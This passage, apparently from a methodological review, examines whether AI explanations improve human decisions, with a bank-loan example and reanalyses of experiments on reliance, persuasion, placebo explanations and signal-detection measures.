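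On beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% when they saw the model's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlights explaining that answer. On all three tasks, people with the model's help did better than people or the model alone, but adding explanations never improved their results significantly. For beer reviews and admission questions, explanations of the model's answer tended to help when the model was right and hurt when it was wrong.

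The reanalysis suggests that the results differed because some tasks left more room for improvement than others. People were poor at spotting fake hotel reviews and were only 61.9% accurate when shown the model's answer alone, so they could have gained at least 25 percentage points by following the model more often. With the beer reviews, people who saw the model's confidence were already 89% accurate, so perfect decisions would have added only 11 points. Guo and colleagues found that explanations helped people spot fake reviews but hardly helped them judge whether reviews were positive or negative, where there was little left to gain. Bansal and colleagues' result on reviews is therefore weak evidence that highlights are useless.

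A lack of room for improvement can account for some null results, but probably not the one on the admission questions. People and the model each got only about two-thirds of them right, which left plenty of room for better answers, yet explanations written with expert help made no significant difference.

The positive result with fake reviews also needs caution, because most of the benefit may have come from the presence of highlighting rather than from which words were highlighted. Lai and Tan included a group that saw the model's answer with ten randomly chosen words highlighted. In the reanalysis, the real heatmap raised accuracy by 0.10 compared with the model's answer alone, and the random one raised it by 0.07, with overlapping intervals around the two estimates.

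Lai and Tan's figures suggest how this could happen. People with the real heatmap followed the model on 78.7% of reviews, and people with the random one followed it on 73.4%. The model was 87% accurate, so people who followed it on a random 78.7% of reviews would be right about 71% of the time, close to the 72.5% that people with the real heatmap achieved. The heatmap seems to have made people follow a good model more often without helping them much to see where it was wrong. The behavioral value counts this as a benefit, which it was for this model, but following a less accurate model more often could have made people's decisions worse.

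### Information that people and models don't share

The room for improvement also depends on how much the model's information overlaps with what people already use. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) proves that, for an ideal decision-maker, more overlap and greater human expertise each reduce the gain from an AI system's advice. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, show that if the model tends to be right where the person is wrong, a decision-maker can find strategies that guarantee a better expected payoff. Even a very accurate model may do little to improve the decisions of the bank's officers if it makes the same mistakes they do.

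Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, turn this into a general measure. For any source of information, whether a single feature, a model's prediction or another person's judgment, they calculate how much it would add to the ideal decision-maker's payoff if she already knew someone's decisions. The measure also works in reverse, to find what people know that the model doesn't use.

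One of their examples uses judgments from 5,524 people who tried to tell real videos from deepfakes. The AI system's predictions contained about 65% of the information value available from all the sources combined, and people's own decisions contained about 15%. When people had seen the predictions, their decisions still contained only about 30%, so they left much of the predictions' information unused. One cue they neglected, a flickering face, would have added more to people's decisions than to the AI system's.

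A standard SHAP chart doesn't separate what the reader has missed from what she already knows, so Guo, Wu and colleagues modified it. Their version, ILIV-SHAP, divides up the expected payoff that the prediction adds to the person's own decision, rather than the prediction itself. A feature gets a high score if it contributes information that people tend not to use. Calculating these scores requires unaided human decisions on the same task, which the researchers collected beforehand.

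They tested it with 421 people who estimated the prices of 12 houses, first alone and then with a model's prediction. So that the model could use information that people couldn't, the researchers disguised two of the six features as "Feature X" and "Feature Y" and changed their scales. One model used all six features, and the other used only the four that people could understand. The researchers added noise to the first model's data so that the two were about equally accurate, with average errors of 14.3% and 14.5%. In the ILIV-SHAP condition, people saw an ordinary SHAP table that highlighted the rows where the model could add a lot of information.

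| What people saw with the six-feature model's prediction | Reduction in average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| No explanation | 5.96 |
| SHAP | 5.88 |
| SHAP with ILIV-SHAP highlights | 6.94 |

Ordinary SHAP added nothing here, but the highlights improved estimates by about one point, and their interval doesn't overlap with either of the others. With the four-feature model, people who saw the highlights reduced their error by 5.31 points, compared with an average of 5.96 across all three conditions, so the highlights seem to have been worse than the alternatives when the model had less to add.

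The choice of model mattered less than expected. The six-feature model's estimated complementary value was more than twice that of the four-feature model, but averaged over the three conditions, it reduced error by 6.24 points, compared with 5.96 for the four-feature model. Guo, Wu and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept because they created the missing knowledge themselves by disguising features. The gaps in a loan officer's knowledge are likely to be less clearly defined.

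In a later project, *ComplLLM*, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to pick out findings in a text that an existing recommendation leaves out and that would improve on it. At the bank, it might read Judith's correspondence and mention a new job that the credit model didn't use. This would help the same reader at the same moment as an explanation would, though it doesn't explain the model's output in the usual sense.

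In one experiment, 232 people judged whether conversations with a chatbot were toxic. Everyone saw a recommendation from one demographic group of annotators, and the correct answer was the majority view of all annotators. People were right 49.8% of the time with only the recommendation and 60.9% when they also saw the findings. In a third condition, people saw direct predictions from a model trained on the text and the recommendation. These predictions had the highest theoretical value of any help offered, but people who saw them were right only 48.2% of the time, which shows that people can fall far short of the theoretical maximum.

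### What the estimates depend on

All of these estimates require a known payoff, and changing the payoff can completely change the result. In the worked loan example, the file is worth $250 per applicant if a default costs $2,000. If a default costs less than $1,000, the bank should lend to everyone, and if it costs more than $9,000, it should lend to nobody. In both cases the file is worth nothing. The payoff also has to be calculated from someone's point of view. The bank's figures leave out the harm a wrongful refusal does to Judith, and in the biopsy example, a doctor who does no biopsy gets the same score whether or not the patient is ill.

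Guo and colleagues suggest a check for when payoffs are uncertain. They take the smallest value the information has across all possible switching points, the probabilities at which the best action changes. This check is too strict for judging whether a task has room for improvement. The two kinds of loan file give repayment chances of 90% and 50%, so the file can't change the best action when the switching point is outside that range, and the smallest value is zero. The check works better for comparing two sources of information. If one is worth at least as much as the other at every switching point, it is at least as good whatever the payoff.

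When the inputs are texts or images, Guo and colleagues have to group similar ones before they can estimate these values, as they do for mutual information. An officer who reads an applicant's actual letter may notice something that the grouping discarded, and could then do better than the estimated maximum. A low estimate may therefore mean either that there is little to gain or that the groups were too coarse. Guo and colleagues recommend showing people the grouped information in any later experiment, which would keep the comparison fair but make the task less like the real one.

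People may also know things that aren't in the file. Suppose the officer talks to the applicants and learns enough that, of the 20 people with irregular incomes she would lend to, 18 repay. Without any help, she would earn the bank $420 per applicant, which is more than the supposed maximum of $350 based on the file alone. An explanation that persuaded her to lend to everyone with a steady income and nobody else would reduce her earnings to that maximum, costing the bank $70 per applicant.

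The human-complementary value allows for some of this, because it includes the officer's own decisions. The ideal decision-maker could earn $490 using both her decisions and the file. But Guo and colleagues have to assume that whatever people know eventually affects what they decide, and a yes-or-no decision reveals very little of what someone knows. If the officer learned in conversation that an applicant was about to start a better job but refused him anyway, the data would not show that she knew about the job.

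## Running an experiment on decisions, and what such experiments have found

If a decision leaves room for improvement, the next step is to test whether an explanation improves it. The bank would do this with a randomized experiment in which loan officers decide files with different kinds of help.

### Comparing three groups

The researcher randomly assigns officers to three groups. One group sees only the applicant's file, another also sees the model's recommendation, and the third sees both plus an explanation. All three groups should decide the same files, since one might otherwise get easier ones. Keeping each officer in one group is safer than varying the help from file to file, because an officer might learn something about the model from the explanations and use it on files that come without them.

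The explanation's effect is the difference in results between officers who see it along with the recommendation and officers who see only the recommendation. Comparing the explanation group with unaided officers would also count the effect of the recommendation itself. The puzzle experiment by Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, shows how large this mistake can be. Students solved 24.6% of the visual puzzles alone, 53.5% when they saw an AI system's answer, and 57.0% when they also saw an explanation by a language model. The explanation seems to add 32 percentage points when compared with no help, but only 3.5 when compared with the answer alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. That difference is also hard to interpret because the groups did not all work on the same puzzles.

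The output-alone group should see everything the bank would show its officers anyway. If their screens already display the model's confidence, both groups should see it, as in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues. Otherwise the result mixes the effect of the explanation with the effect of the confidence score.

### Stakes, files and participants

Participants need a reason to care about the decision. Cohen and colleagues paid 10 shekels for each correct answer, which suits a puzzle but not a loan decision. In the earlier example, the bank earned $1,000 from a repaid loan and lost $2,000 on a default, so it should lend only if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds. A participant paid the same for every correct answer should lend whenever that chance is above one half. To match the bank's interests, experimenters should deduct twice as much for a default as they pay for a repaid loan.

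The files should be real past cases, so that the researcher can check the decisions against what happened. But the bank knows the outcomes only for people it lent to, so the results may not hold for the riskier applicants it refused.

Loan officers should take part if possible. Students and crowd workers cost less, but they may learn things from an explanation that an experienced officer already knows. Working conditions also matter, because a volunteer with plenty of time may study an explanation that an officer with many files to review would skip.

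### How many people it takes

Suppose the bank wants to detect a rise in correct decisions from 60% to 65%. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. Each group then needs this many independent judgments:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

1.96 and 0.84 are the values from the normal distribution for the two risks. With p₁ = 0.60 and p₂ = 0.65, n is 7.84 × 0.4675 / 0.0025, or about 1,470.

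Judgments by the same officer aren't independent, because careful officers do better across their files than careless ones. To allow for this, the researcher multiplies n by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of files per officer and ρ is the correlation between judgments by the same officer. With 20 files each and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.95, so each group needs about 2,860 judgments, or 143 officers.

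| Files per person | Judgments per group | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,470 | 1,470 |
| 10 | 2,130 | 213 |
| 20 | 2,860 | 143 |
| 40 | 4,320 | 108 |

Each extra file helps less than the one before, and even with an unlimited number of files, each group would need about 73 officers. If everyone decides the same 20 files, adding officers makes the result more precise for those files but doesn't show that it holds for other files. A better design uses several sets of files and gives each set to some officers in every group.

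Measuring overreliance takes even more people, because only files where the model's recommendation is wrong can show it. If the model is right 80% of the time, an officer's 20 files contain about four wrong recommendations. Each group then needs about 420 people to detect a fall from 40% to 35% in how often officers follow wrong recommendations.

Researchers therefore often include more errors than the model would normally make, but then the overall accuracy in the experiment doesn't predict accuracy at work. A partial remedy is to measure accuracy separately for right and wrong recommendations and combine the two using the model's real accuracy, m:

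expected accuracy = m × (accuracy when the model is right) + (1 − m) × (accuracy when the model is wrong)

This assumes people would treat each recommendation as they did in the experiment. They may not, since someone who sees the model get every second file wrong has good reason to stop trusting it. The main comparison should use a realistic error rate if the bank can find enough participants.

### Beating both the person and the model

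A person and a model achieve complementary performance if together they do better than either would alone:

team's performance > the higher of (person's performance, model's performance)

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, call it human-AI synergy when a person and a model together do better than either alone. They describe a study in which people classified images of birds and judged whether hotel reviews were fake, with help from a model that was right 73% of the time on both tasks. On the birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the model, so the team beat both. On the hotel reviews, people improved from 55% alone to 69% with the model, but they would have done better to follow the model every time.

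Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the model at a task are also better at deciding when to trust it. This is plausible, but the accuracy figures can't confirm it.

An explanation can improve decisions without producing complementary performance. If it raises officers' accuracy from 70% to 75% and the model is right 80% of the time, the officers still do worse than the model alone. That improvement may be good enough if the law requires a person to decide. A person and a model can also do better together than either does alone without help from explanations, as happened in Bansal and colleagues' experiment. The bank should therefore report the explanation's effect and the comparison with the model separately.

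### Averages over many experiments

Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The analysis used 370 effect sizes, and an experiment with several groups or measures could supply more than one. Guo and colleagues call the analysis a meta-analysis of 370 studies, which makes the evidence sound broader than it is.

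The effects are in units of Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical variation between people. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than the better of people alone and the AI system alone, by 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39). This second result depended on which was better alone. When people were better, the combination beat them by 0.46, and when the AI system was better, the combination did worse than it by 0.54.

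Whether participants saw an explanation made no significant difference to the results. Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that researchers may want to give explanations less attention, which is a stronger conclusion than the evidence supports. Experiments with explanations may have differed from those without them in their tasks, models and participants. An average effect near zero could also come from explanations that helped in some experiments and did harm in others.

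In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), the same researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, used AI agents to search for papers on generative AI, read them and extract 1,955 effect sizes from 420 of them. People with AI again did better than people alone (an effect size of 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (0.35). The result for explanations was more favorable this time, as they were associated with larger gains over people working alone.

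This doesn't show that the explanations caused the larger gains, because the comparison is with unaided people and doesn't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the output it came with. Vaccaro and colleagues also tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests, and they call these results exploratory. The automated reading adds some uncertainty. When an agent built on a different model rechecked 30 decisions about which papers to include after a full reading, it agreed with 83% of them. The analysis also found that crowd workers tended to gain less from AI than other participants, which is one more reason for the bank to test its own officers.

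### Experiments in which explanations did not help

*The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, 2025) reports a field experiment with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for social innovation. In the experiment, 72 experts and 156 community screeners evaluated 48 proposals on health equity. One group worked without AI, another saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail each proposal, and the third saw both the recommendation and the reasons for it.

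*AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026), a press report on the newest version of the research, quotes its conclusion that recommendations alone improved decisions, while recommendations with reasons did not. The reasons made people follow GPT-4 more often, especially when it recommended rejection, so they turned down more proposals that should have advanced. Wright calls all 228 participants experienced evaluators, but the Harvard Business School AI Institute describes the 156 community screeners as non-experts.

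The conclusion seems to compare each kind of help with no AI. Two such comparisons can have different results even if the two kinds of help differ only slightly, and Wright doesn't give effect sizes. An independent expert panel decided what counted as correct, and it may be wrong about a new idea. Whether extra rejections do harm overall depends on how much worse it is to lose a good proposal than to advance a weak one.

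*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) also compared predictions alone with predictions accompanied by a language model's explanations. The explanations made people follow the predictions more often but didn't clearly make their decisions more accurate or their confidence better calibrated. People who saw only the predictions followed accurate ones more often than inaccurate ones. Adding explanations made people follow both kinds more often, and the increase was at least as large for inaccurate predictions as for accurate ones.

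In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a biased model. Clinicians read short case descriptions and saw a model's diagnoses, some of which came from deliberately biased models. The biased diagnoses made clinicians less accurate, and image explanations showing what the model had relied on did not reliably restore their accuracy. A clinician might have noticed from such an image that the model had relied on the wrong area, so the study was a fair test of a common argument for explanations.

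### Do language models make the same mistakes as readers?

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) also found no benefit from written explanations, but its judges were two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, rather than people. The model being explained forecast a household's weekly electricity use. In every comparison in the table, the judges already had the input data, SHAP values and the model's usual error. The written explanation only put this information into prose, so the study tests whether prose helps judges who already have the numbers.

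| Task for the judges | Correct without written explanation | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how large the forecast's error was | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| The same task in a second experiment | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| Predict how the forecast would change if an input changed | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate the error after studying five earlier weeks | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognize a forecast from normal data as reliable | 95.0% | 98.3% |
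| Recognize a forecast from corrupted data as unreliable | 30.0% | 15.0% |

For the last row, the researchers replaced the household's recent electricity use with values that were wrong for the season. The explanations described the resulting forecast as if the data made sense, and the judges caught half as many of the bad forecasts and became slightly more willing to accept the good ones. With equal numbers of normal and corrupted cases, overall accuracy would fall from 62.5% to about 57%.

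None of the other differences was statistically significant, but the study had only 60 weeks of test data, so it can't rule out modest gains. In the first two rows, accuracy without the written explanation differed by 3.3 points between the two experiments, although the task and the information were the same, which gives an idea of the noise.

The bank could repeat the corrupted-data test with its own officers. It could change an applicant's salary by a factor of ten, run the credit model on the altered file and see whether officers notice the error. An explanation of the model's decision might draw their attention to the altered salary or make it seem normal.

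### Loans and hiring

*The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all* (Cau and Spano, 2025) is closer to the bank's situation. Cau and Spano reanalyzed data from 146 participants in their earlier loan study and 96 in a similar study of job applications. Some participants saw how much each feature had contributed to the AI system's recommendation. Others saw a more general account of how the system decided, such as a rule. Everyone saw an explanation, so the reanalysis can show which kind worked better but not whether either was better than the recommendation alone.

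When the recommendation was right, people who saw the feature-based explanation made more correct decisions. The reported coefficients imply that, when the system's confidence was low, about 59% of decisions were correct with the explanation and 49% without it. When confidence was high, the figures were about 81% and 73%. The system's confidence had a larger effect than the explanation did.

These gains don't show better judgment, because people would score 100% on cases where the recommendation was correct if an explanation made them accept every recommendation. Cau and Spano also analyzed wrong recommendations, but only those where the system had low confidence.

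That left 133 decisions. The effect of the explanation depended on people's "need for cognition", how much they enjoy thinking hard. Feature-based explanations made people who scored low on it less likely to copy a wrong recommendation, and made people who scored high more likely to copy one. This is the reverse of what one might expect, and the result only just passed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.041). The size of the effect is also unclear, because according to the text people copied between 11% and 28% of the wrong recommendations, but the coefficients imply 62% to 81% for the hiring task. This evidence is too weak to justify a bank choosing different explanations for different officers.

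### When checking is cheaper than solving

Explanations can reduce overreliance if they make errors easy to find. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they would gain from it. They tested this with mazes for which an AI system suggested an exit. A hard maze takes a lot of work to solve, but an explanation that draws the path on the maze is easy to check. Explanations reduced overreliance when they made checking much easier than solving the maze. They reduced it less when the maze was easy or the explanation was hard to follow. People also relied less on wrong suggestions when they could earn more by being right.

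Suppose a loan officer faces the same choice with a model that is wrong on 20% of files. She could decide a file correctly from scratch in 10 minutes, and she would spend up to 20 minutes to avoid a mistake.

1. If she accepts every recommendation, her mistakes cost her the equivalent of 0.2 × 20 = 4 minutes per file.
2. If an explanation lets her find every error in two minutes, checking costs less than accepting, so she should check.
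3. If checking takes nine minutes, accepting is cheaper, and she has no reason to read the explanation.
4. If mistakes matter three times as much to her, accepting costs 12 minutes, and even the nine-minute check is worthwhile.

The same explanation can therefore fail in one experiment and succeed in another where mistakes have worse consequences for people. An officer who ignores a long explanation may also be making a sensible choice.

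The clearest recent evidence of a gain comes from the logic questions in the study by Cohen and colleagues. Each group of 20 students answered ten questions with help from ChatGPT-5, which got six of them right.

| What came with the AI system's answer | Followed when it was right | Corrected when it was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Explanation by the language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
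| Explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probabilities for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The language model's explanations improved both kinds of decision, so they did more than make people agree with the model. The students who saw them also did better than the model alone, which was right on 60% of the questions. But no group worked without help, so the experiment can't establish complementary performance.

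People's advantage over the model would shrink if the model were more accurate. If people kept the same habits and the model were right on 90% of questions, their expected accuracy would be 0.9 × 89.2% + 0.1 × 47.5% = 85%. This is far better than the 59% expected with the answer alone, but worse than the 90% they would get by following the model every time. With these habits, people beat the model only if it is right less than about 81% of the time.

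A gain of 24 points is large enough to take seriously even in a small study. If one person's judgments correlate at 0.05, groups of this size can reliably detect differences of about 17 points. The gain is less certain to hold for other questions, because everyone answered the same ten. The paper also reports identical test statistics for overall accuracy and for the correction of wrong answers, so one of them is probably a mistake.

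On the visual puzzles, people who saw the language model's explanations corrected 16.2% of the wrong answers, compared with 37.5% for people who saw probabilities, though the differences between groups were not quite statistically significant. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a written argument is easy to follow when the question is also written, but that readers have to translate a written account of a picture back into shapes. This fits the idea that it matters how hard an explanation is to check. But the study also used different language models for the puzzles and the logic questions, and the experts' written explanations helped much less than the language model's on the same logic questions. The prompt asked ChatGPT-5 to comment on every answer option, which may have made the options easier to compare.

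### Does an explanation have to let people verify the answer?

To account for these mixed results, *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2024) argues that explanations rarely produce complementary performance because they rarely let people verify the AI system's recommendation. Anyone can verify a path through a maze by tracing it. But a loan officer can read every bar in a chart of Judith's credit rating and salary and still not know whether she will repay.

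Guo and colleagues object that an explanation can help without revealing whether the recommendation is right, because it may help people use something else they know. Their example is a statement of the model's overall accuracy. The statement is the same for every case, so it can't verify any single recommendation, but if the accuracy is low, it may lead people to rely more on their own information.

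To make the objection precise, they divide the value of the case file between what the explanation conveys by itself and what remains. As before, R is the best expected payoff with the information in brackets. X is the file, Z is the explanation, and ∅ means no information about the case:

R(X) − R(∅) = [R(Z) − R(∅)] + [R(X) − R(Z)]

The first bracket on the right is the value of the explanation to someone who sees nothing else. The second is the value the file could still add, and an explanation may help people use that information too. In their reanalysis of Lai and Tan's experiment with fake hotel reviews, heatmaps and similar reviews alone provided about 40% to 50% of the total value. In the simulated biopsy decisions, similar patients provided more value than LIME or SHAP did, but every kind of explanation provided much less than the full file. Judging explanations only by what they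 convey on their own would miss any help they give people in using the file.

People can achieve complementary performance without verifying anything. In an earlier example, the model's refusals were right 90% of the time when the stated reason was debt and 50% when it was the applicant's postcode, and each reason accounted for half of the refusals. Suppose an officer working alone makes the right decision on 75% of the files in each group. If she follows the model when the reason is debt and decides for herself when it is the postcode, she is right on (90% + 75%) / 2 = 82.5% of these files, compared with 75% on her own and 70% for the model. She could tell from the stated reason when to trust the model less, but not whether a particular refusal was right.

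Verifiability is therefore not strictly necessary. But the objection works best against a narrow reading of Fok and Weld, in which the explanation must reveal the answer by itself. A path through a maze is easy to check with the maze in view, but reveals very little without it. Similarly, the officer needs the file to confirm that "the salary on page 3 doesn't match the payslip on page 12". On a broader reading, people can check the explanation against the material it refers to. Verification is then one way an explanation can help people use the file, which is compatible with Guo and colleagues' framework.

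Lai and Tan's experiment also only partly supports the objection. The sentence about the model's accuracy helped people at least as much as the explanations did, although it didn't help them verify any predictions. This is evidence against the claim that only verifiable explanations improve decisions. But people still did worse than the model, so the experiment doesn't contradict Fok and Weld's claim about complementary performance.

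A bank officer can use the model's reasons to judge when to trust it only if she knows how often each reason goes with a correct refusal, which the bank can't easily find out. She needs only the file to check a salary against a payslip, but that check won't show whether Judith will repay.

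## Separating what an explanation tells people from how far it persuades them

An explanation can persuade a loan officer to accept more of the model's recommendations without helping her judge them. Accepting more of them still raises her accuracy if the model is usually right. To tell information from persuasion, researchers have to look separately at how people respond when the model is right and when it is wrong.

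Let m be the share of outputs that are right. The hit rate, H, is the share of right outputs that people accept, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of wrong outputs that they accept. If each decision has two options, then

accuracy = m × H + (1 − m) × (1 − F)

People's accuracy depends on how often the model is right (m), how often they accept its decision when it is right (H), and how often they accept it when it is wrong (F). If they are correct whenever they accept a right decision or reject a wrong one, an explanation that raises H and F by the same amount, t, changes their accuracy by (2m − 1) × t. Even a meaningless explanation that does this will therefore raise accuracy if the model is right more than half the time.

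In this invented example, two explanations have the same effect on accuracy for very different reasons:

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy if the model is right 80% of the time | Accuracy if it is right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 70% | 40% | 68% | 65% |
| Explanation A | 85% | 60% | 76% | 62.5% |
| Explanation B | 75% | 20% | 76% | 77.5% |

Officers accept more of the model's outputs, right or wrong, when they see explanation A, but they catch far more errors when they see explanation B. A bank that tested both while its model was right 80% of the time would see no difference in the officers' overall accuracy, and it might discover the difference only after the model got worse.

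*The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (Herman, 2017) distinguishes descriptive explanations, which are as faithful to the model as their format allows, from persuasive ones, which give up some faithfulness to suit the user's knowledge and preferences. People tend to trust a model that matches their expectations, so an explanation can score well in a test with users by matching expectations that are wrong. Herman adds that researchers publish and copy the methods that score best, so the field could drift towards explanations that people like.

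Herman's category is broad enough to include simplifying an explanation so that people can follow it. One proposed remedy is to build a faithful explanation first and adapt it to the reader in a separate step, so that researchers can see how much faithfulness the adaptation loses. This would help an auditor who needs to know how the model works. It wouldn't show whether a loan officer accepts the right outputs, because even a faithful explanation can make a wrong output convincing.

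### Sensitivity and acceptance bias

Signal detection theory turns the two rates into separate measures of the officer's judgment and her willingness to accept outputs. It assumes that she forms an impression of how likely each output is to be right. Right outputs seem more likely to be right on average, but some wrong outputs seem more likely to be right than some right ones. She accepts an output if her impression of it is above some threshold.

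sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

acceptance bias = [z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a normal distribution, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Sensitivity is the distance between the average impressions that right and wrong outputs make, and it is 0 for someone who can't tell them apart. Acceptance bias is 0 for someone who favors neither accepting nor rejecting outputs, and it rises as she lowers her threshold for accepting them. Textbooks usually give the bias with the opposite sign.

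In the example, officers without explanations have a sensitivity of 0.78 and an acceptance bias of 0.14. Explanation A leaves their sensitivity at 0.78 and raises the bias to 0.64. Explanation B raises their sensitivity to 1.52 and lowers the bias slightly, to −0.08. With explanation A, H minus F falls from 30 points to 25, which looks like worse judgment. Under the theory, the fall comes from the lower threshold, because percentages have less room to move as they approach 100%.

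The formulas assume that impressions of right and wrong outputs are equally variable, which may not be true. They also give no finite result when a rate is 0% or 100%, because z is infinite there. Someone who judges only four right and four wrong outputs will often have a rate of 0% or 100%, so researchers may have to pool people's answers. If people have different thresholds, pooling tends to make their sensitivity look lower than it is.

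### Five ways to present an answer

Palod and colleagues ran an experiment that allows this calculation. They recruited high school graduates and gave each eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. The problems were meant to be too hard for the participants to solve but familiar enough that they could follow an explanation. Everyone saw answers from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, half of which were wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment.

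Five groups of 25 people took part. One group saw only the answer. The other four each saw the answer with R1's full reasoning trace, a summary of that trace, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it. Different models wrote the summaries and the arguments.

The hit rates in this table come from the paper's pooled results. The false-alarm rates are calculated from those hit rates and the paper's accuracy figures, and they differ by at most 1.2 points from the false-alarm rates the paper lists. The last three columns are not in the paper and are calculated from the hit and false-alarm rates.

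| What came with the answer | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Sensitivity | Acceptance bias | Bits about correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.9% | 53.3% | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.004 |
| Argument for the answer | 75.0% | 58.4% | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.022 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | 0.19 | 0.032 |
| Summary of the trace | 64.6% | 52.2% | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.011 |
| Reasoning trace | 76.0% | 55.2% | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.035 |

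The last column gives the mutual information between people's judgments and whether the answers were correct. A perfect judge would score 1 bit, so all five groups were close to guessing. The column measures only the information reflected in people's judgments, and the explanations may have contained more that people missed.

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments were persuasive but not informative, and that only the two-sided arguments really helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their pooled figures don't support such a sharp division. The trace made people more willing to accept answers, raising acceptance bias from 0.18 to 0.42, but it also raised sensitivity from 0.19 to 0.58, slightly more than the two-sided arguments did. The one-sided argument also raised both measures. The two-sided arguments differed in raising sensitivity while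 leaving acceptance bias almost unchanged.

People who saw two-sided arguments accepted more right answers and rejected more wrong ones than people who saw the answer alone. People who saw the summary also did both, though by small margins, in each of the paper's two sets of acceptance rates. The paper incorrectly states that only the people who saw two-sided arguments did both.

None of these differences is reliable, because each group made at most 200 judgments. The trace's advantage in sensitivity over the answer alone is 0.38 (95% interval about −0.12 to 0.89), and the advantage for the two-sided arguments is 0.34 (−0.16 to 0.84). Both intervals treat the judgments as independent. The experiment therefore can't establish that either explanation improved people's judgment, let alone which one helped more. Reliably detecting a difference of 0.3 would take roughly 145 people per group with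 eight problems each, and more if judgments by the same person are correlated.

The choice of measure also affects the paper's conclusions. Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. By this measure, every kind of explanation reduced false trust, from 47.3% among people who saw only the answer to between 40.9% and 43.9% in the other groups. Yet they write in the introduction that traces and one-sided arguments increased it. The measure also depends heavily on how often the model is right. If people kept the same habits with a model that was right 90% of the time, false trust would be between 7% and 9% in every group.

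In the experiment, people were right 60.4% of the time with two-sided arguments and 58.3% with one-sided ones. If they behaved the same way with a model that was right 90% of the time, they would be right about 66% of the time with two-sided arguments and 72% with one-sided ones. A bank with a fairly accurate model would then choose the one-sided argument, even though it helped people less in finding the model's errors.

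Participants also rated the one-sided arguments as more helpful. They found them helpful for understanding how the AI system reached its answer in 83% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the traces. But a different model wrote those arguments after R1 had answered. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they didn't, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. The ratings were clearly tied more to acceptance than to good judgment. These figures don't show that helpful traces misled people, since some participants may have called a trace helpful because they had already decided to accept the answer.

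### Placebo explanations

Palod and colleagues had no group that saw meaningless text, so some of the effects in their study could come from the mere presence of an explanation. A placebo explanation tests for this. It looks like a real one but carries no information about the case. Suppose the bank adds a placebo to its experiment, with a model that is right 80% of the time:

| What officers see with the recommendation | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Acceptance bias |
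|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% | 40% | 68% | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| Placebo explanation | 80% | 52% | 74% | 0.79 | 0.45 |
| Real explanation | 84% | 45% | 78% | 1.12 | 0.43 |

Officers are about 10 points more accurate with the real explanation, but the placebo alone gives them more than half of that gain. Having something to read raises their acceptance bias, and the explanation's content raises their sensitivity. The randomly highlighted words in the hotel-review experiment were the same kind of placebo, and produced much of the real heatmap's benefit.

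Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023), in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, cite a 2019 study by Eiband and colleagues in which explanations that conveyed no information affected trust about as much as real ones. In Spillner and colleagues' own study, 80 people guessed whether each of ten old songs had come first or last in the Eurovision Song Contest, then saw predictions supposedly made by an AI system trained on artists, countries and lyrics. The researchers deliberately made half of the predictions wrong. Half the participants also read reasons for the predictions, which ChatGPT had written around a randomly chosen line of each song.

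These bogus reasons had little effect. When a prediction contradicted a participant's first answer, people in both groups switched about 8% of the time. When switching was a mistake, people switched 7% of the time with reasons and 9% without. People who read the reasons reported slightly more trust in the system (a median of −0.22 versus −0.55, on a scale from −2 to 2), but only 31 people completed that questionnaire. None of these differences was statistically significant.

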